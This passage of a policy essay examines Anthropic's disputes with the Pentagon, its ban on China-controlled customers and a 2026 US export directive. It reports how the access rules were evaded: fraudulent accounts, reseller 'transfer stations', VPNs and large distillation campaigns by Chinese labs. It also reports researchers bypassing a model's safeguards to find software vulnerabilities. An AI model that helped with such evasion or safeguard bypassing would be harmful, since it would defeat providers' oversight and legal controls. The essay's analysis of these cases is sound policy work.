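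Other critics focus on the ruling's breadth. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own statements about the law described different threats. The technology trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. That seems right, because under the majority's reasoning, a software company that builds a limit into its product and refuses to remove it may be treated as such a risk, even if it has been fully open about the limit.

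### Claude on the battlefield

The public policy prohibits using Claude for "battlefield management", but the Pentagon began using it in connection with "various military operations" in 2024, according to an April 2026 D.C. Circuit order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

This does not show that the Pentagon broke the rules. The Pentagon's own terms were looser than the public policy, and Anthropic does not define "battlefield management". The phrase appears in a ban on tracking people without their consent, so it may cover using Claude to track enemy fighters but not using it to plan fuel deliveries. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's terms contained the same ban.

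The details of the operation that caused friction in early 2026 are also unclear. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the contract clearly permitted. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised it with a software supplier. The court record does not show what Claude did or what worried the executive. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

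The military has since confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict, with humans making the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). This alone does not establish that Claude was one of these tools, or what part it played.

### Objections to the exceptions

Critics can fairly complain that the public cannot read the exceptions. Anthropic described them in general terms in 2024, but someone relying on that description in January 2026 would not have known that the Pentagon could use Claude for offensive cyber operations. Secrecy makes sense for the details of an intelligence contract, but less so for the categories of permitted use, which Anthropic published in 2024 and which later appeared in an open court ruling.

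Anthropic alone decides whether the safeguards are adequate. This is also a problem, because it earns money from these contracts and cannot check how an agency uses the model once the agency has it. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 shows that it will sometimes turn down a valuable customer, but not that its judgement is reliable in cases that never become public.

Supporters of the Pentagon worry, conversely, that Anthropic has too much control. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. case, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". But a restriction that both sides know about in advance is a weak veto, since the Pentagon can choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

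The objection is stronger against case-by-case exceptions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to cross one of its two limits. If he is right, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer in the middle of an operation. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a fixed rule would have been easier to plan around.

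Civil liberties groups defend the limit on surveillance. ACLU and CDT (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon and other agencies already collect a lot of data, and warned of the dangers of applying AI to it. A model could read millions of people's records, far more than analysts ever could. A contract with one supplier is weak protection against this because the Pentagon can use a competitor's model, and only Congress or the courts could impose a limit on every supplier.

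Anthropic named only two uses it would refuse, which may have implied that its other bans are negotiable. In 2024 it had promised to keep the ban on disinformation campaigns for government agencies. In the 2026 talks it offered to drop "most" restrictions, and it is unclear from the court's account whether the disinformation ban was one of them. The Pentagon's demand would have covered any disinformation campaign abroad that American law permits. Anthropic could reply that Claude's training would still make it refuse some of these requests, but the D.C. Circuit treated such refusals as part of the security risk.

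## The bar on companies controlled from China and other unsupported regions

Anthropic bars people and businesses in China, Russia and other "unsupported regions" from using its services. In September 2025, it extended the ban to companies elsewhere whose owners control them from those regions.

### From location to ownership

The earlier rule depended on where the user was. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers of Google's cloud service Vertex allowed them and their users to use Claude only "in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports". Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists these places, which include Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia.

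A Chinese company could get around this rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and using Claude there. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions were doing this. It therefore barred organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

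Anthropic announced this as a change to its terms of service. The detailed rule is in the Supported Regions Policy, a separate document that Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate. The 2026 Usage Policy prohibits accessing Claude, or giving others access, "in violation of our Supported Regions Policy". It doesn't restate the ownership test.

The bar also affects companies with no Chinese owners. If a Singapore software firm builds a product on Claude and sells it to a Chinese-controlled client, the firm breaks the Usage Policy and may have to defend Anthropic against any resulting lawsuit.

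The 2026 update caused some confusion about when the ownership rule began. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, presented the bar on Russian-controlled organisations as starting on 12 November. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of the supported regions page and found them identical. Anthropic had called the update a clarification.

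### Applying the ownership test

Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore firm. Multiplying the percentages gives the Beijing company an indirect stake of 36%, which is below the threshold. Tracing control one step at a time gives a different result, because the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the Singapore firm.

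Anthropic bars the Singapore firm on either reading, because a company headquartered in Hong Kong, itself an unsupported region, directly owns 60% of it.

The choice matters if the holding company is in Dubai, which is in a supported country. The current policy appears to support the step-by-step reading. According to Meduza, it covers companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions "directly or indirectly" hold a controlling stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the test as majority ownership or control. The Beijing company has control because it can choose who runs the Dubai company and, through it, who runs the Singapore firm, even though its economic share is only 36%. Neither account gives a formula for calculating indirect ownership, so it is unclear whether the firm also counts as majority-owned.

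Anthropic gave majority ownership as one example of control, so an investor with 30% of a company's shares but most of the votes could also bring the company under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban applies if two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30%. Anthropic's announcement refers to ownership by "companies" in the plural, which suggests adding the stakes together, but it does not address investors who act independently.

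The current policy also covers control by individuals, whereas the 50% example in the 2025 announcement mentioned only companies. A Singapore start-up whose majority owner lives in Shanghai is therefore ineligible. It is less clear whether the start-up would be eligible if that owner were a Chinese citizen living in Singapore. Meduza refers to people "from" unsupported regions, which could plausibly include such an owner, but EconoTimes refers to people "there", which could not.

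### Anthropic's reasons and what rivals do

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Laws can force companies controlled by authoritarian states to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. These companies could use Claude to build products that end up serving a hostile military. They could also use it to improve their own AI models, including through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

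An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. The executive also acknowledged that rivals might win some of the lost business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The cost suggests that the policy was more than symbolic, although Anthropic, then valued at $183 billion, could afford it. The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that could lose access.

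Other American companies already kept products such as ChatGPT out of China. But Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), considered Anthropic's move the first formal public ban of its kind.

OpenAI's published rule for its API still depends on location. OpenAI warns that it may block accounts that access the service, or offer access to it, outside supported countries. Under that wording, a Chinese company's subsidiary in a supported country is eligible. EconoTimes reports that since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also screened outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, and that these platforms must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

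### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would check who owns a customer. Its commercial terms let it ask customers to verify their identity but contain no warranty about ownership. A customer with a complicated chain of holding companies could therefore sign up without having to say who controls it.

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). It may ask for a government ID and a selfie, for example after someone connects from an unsupported region or resells access. Some users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others passed the check and kept using Claude. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many checks it had made or accounts it had closed.

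These checks are poorly suited to the ownership rule because a passport does not show who owns the user's employer, or even where the user lives. Under the published tests, a Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris is eligible, while a French citizen who works for a Chinese-controlled company there is not. The mixed results suggest that Anthropic does not reject everyone with a Chinese passport, but the users' reports do not establish why it closed some accounts.

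Large companies also got around the bar. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant, a Chinese payments company, had reached Claude Code "through workarounds", according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also names ByteDance and lists overseas entities and cloud services among the routes. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds Microsoft's Azure cloud and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts.

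Individuals and start-ups can buy access from resellers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a 2026 article in WIRED, describes accounts for sale on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram, as well as "transfer stations", businesses that buy API access outside China and pass it on to customers inside. Requests sent this way can look to Anthropic as if they came from the reseller. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, told WIRED that the company uses identity verification and other evolving systems to detect unauthorised access, and that it has worked to disrupt these networks.

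### Distillation by Chinese laboratories

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed public evidence of evasion, reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
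| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

A laboratory that wants to distil Claude might send it thousands of programming problems and train its own model on the answers. It might also ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, as Anthropic said DeepSeek did, so that its model learns the steps as well as the result. A single request of this kind looks ordinary, but Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns by their volume and repetition, with hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations of the same prompt.

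Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence than the account data, since an honest customer might also switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its attribution.

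The laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic said it had since built new detection systems, shared technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers, and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types that fraudsters had exploited most.

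The accusations continued. In June 2026 Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another very large distillation campaign, The News International reports.

Fortune (2026) describes a debate over where illegitimate distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", since AI companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But it objects that the laboratories lacked permission, and its Usage Policy prohibits using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without authorisation.

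Distillation is therefore a weaker argument for the ownership rule than it first appears. The contracts already banned it. Anthropic's 2024 Vertex terms, for example, did not let customers use Claude to train competing models. The three laboratories also used fake accounts, which a rule about declared owners does little to stop. But the rule adds the power to refuse an openly Chinese-owned subsidiary before it distils anything, without having to prove the subsidiary's intentions.

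### Objections to the ownership rule

If determined companies can evade the rule, it may mainly hurt those that obey it. A large Chinese group with careful lawyers would stop using Claude, while a less scrupulous competitor would buy access from a reseller. This is a serious problem, but the rule still has some use, because a company that depends on a reseller can lose access overnight and has to send its data through a stranger's servers. The rule probably does more to stop Chinese companies from openly building products on Claude than to stop a programmer in Shanghai from using it.

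The rule also applies to companies with no meaningful link to the Chinese state. For example, the Malaysian subsidiary of a restaurant chain based in China cannot use Claude to answer customers' emails, even though the emails have no obvious military value. Anthropic argues that the law can compel such companies to cooperate with the state regardless of where they operate or what their managers want. This argument is reasonable for a company with sensitive data or AI researchers, but much weaker for a restaurant. Anthropic announced no exemption for low-risk businesses. A blanket rule means Anthropic does not have to investigate each company's ties to the state, which could be harder than finding out who owns it.

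Anthropic's concern about authoritarian governments does not fully explain which regions it supports. Its list of supported regions includes Vietnam and Turkmenistan, whose governments can also pressure companies. The risk of helping a rival AI industry better explains the focus on China.

Excluding Chinese customers may also help Chinese AI companies. If a business in Shenzhen cannot buy Claude, it may pay a domestic developer instead, and that developer can spend the money on better models. AFP's report on the 2025 rule, carried by Free Malaysia Today, linked OpenAI's absence from China to the growth of Chinese models.

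However, access to Claude can help those companies too, because they can distil it. It is unclear which effect is larger. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told WIRED that Chinese models were still six to nine months behind American ones and that Chinese developers overwhelmingly preferred tools such as Claude Code. This suggests that the restrictions had not ended demand for Claude by mid-2026, but it doesn't show how quickly Chinese models would have improved without the restrictions.

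### The 2026 export control directive

The US government imposed a very different restriction at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

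Anthropic's own rule depends on location and ownership, while the directive depended on nationality. The two could therefore give opposite results for the same person:

| User | Anthropic's regional rule | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| A German citizen at a German company in Berlin | Allowed | Barred |
| A Chinese citizen at an American company in California | Allowed | Barred |
| An American citizen at a Chinese-controlled company in Singapore | Barred | Not barred |

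Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off the two models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Kimi K2.7 is made by Moonshot, one of the laboratories Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude. If Anthropic is right about the flaws, the directive kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something that a Chinese model could also do.

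Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow way around a model's safeguards should not lead to a recall, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

Critics could ask for more transparency from Anthropic too, since it does not publish how it checks ownership or how many customers it has excluded. The comparison has limits, because a company that Anthropic turns away can go to a competitor, while Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the government. But a customer that loses Claude because Anthropic is mistaken about its owners also needs to know what evidence would correct the error.

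The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June the Commerce Department ended the directive, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users globally on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to let the government test powerful new models earlier.

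Alex Lo, a columnist for the South China Morning Post, argued during the suspension that it advertised Chinese open models to the rest of the world (Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*). His objection is stronger against the directive than against Anthropic's ownership rule. A hospital in Berlin that lost Fable 5 without warning had a reason to prefer a model that it could run on its own computers and that neither Anthropic nor the US government could switch off. Anthropic's rule doesn't give the hospital that reason unless its owners are in an unsupported region.
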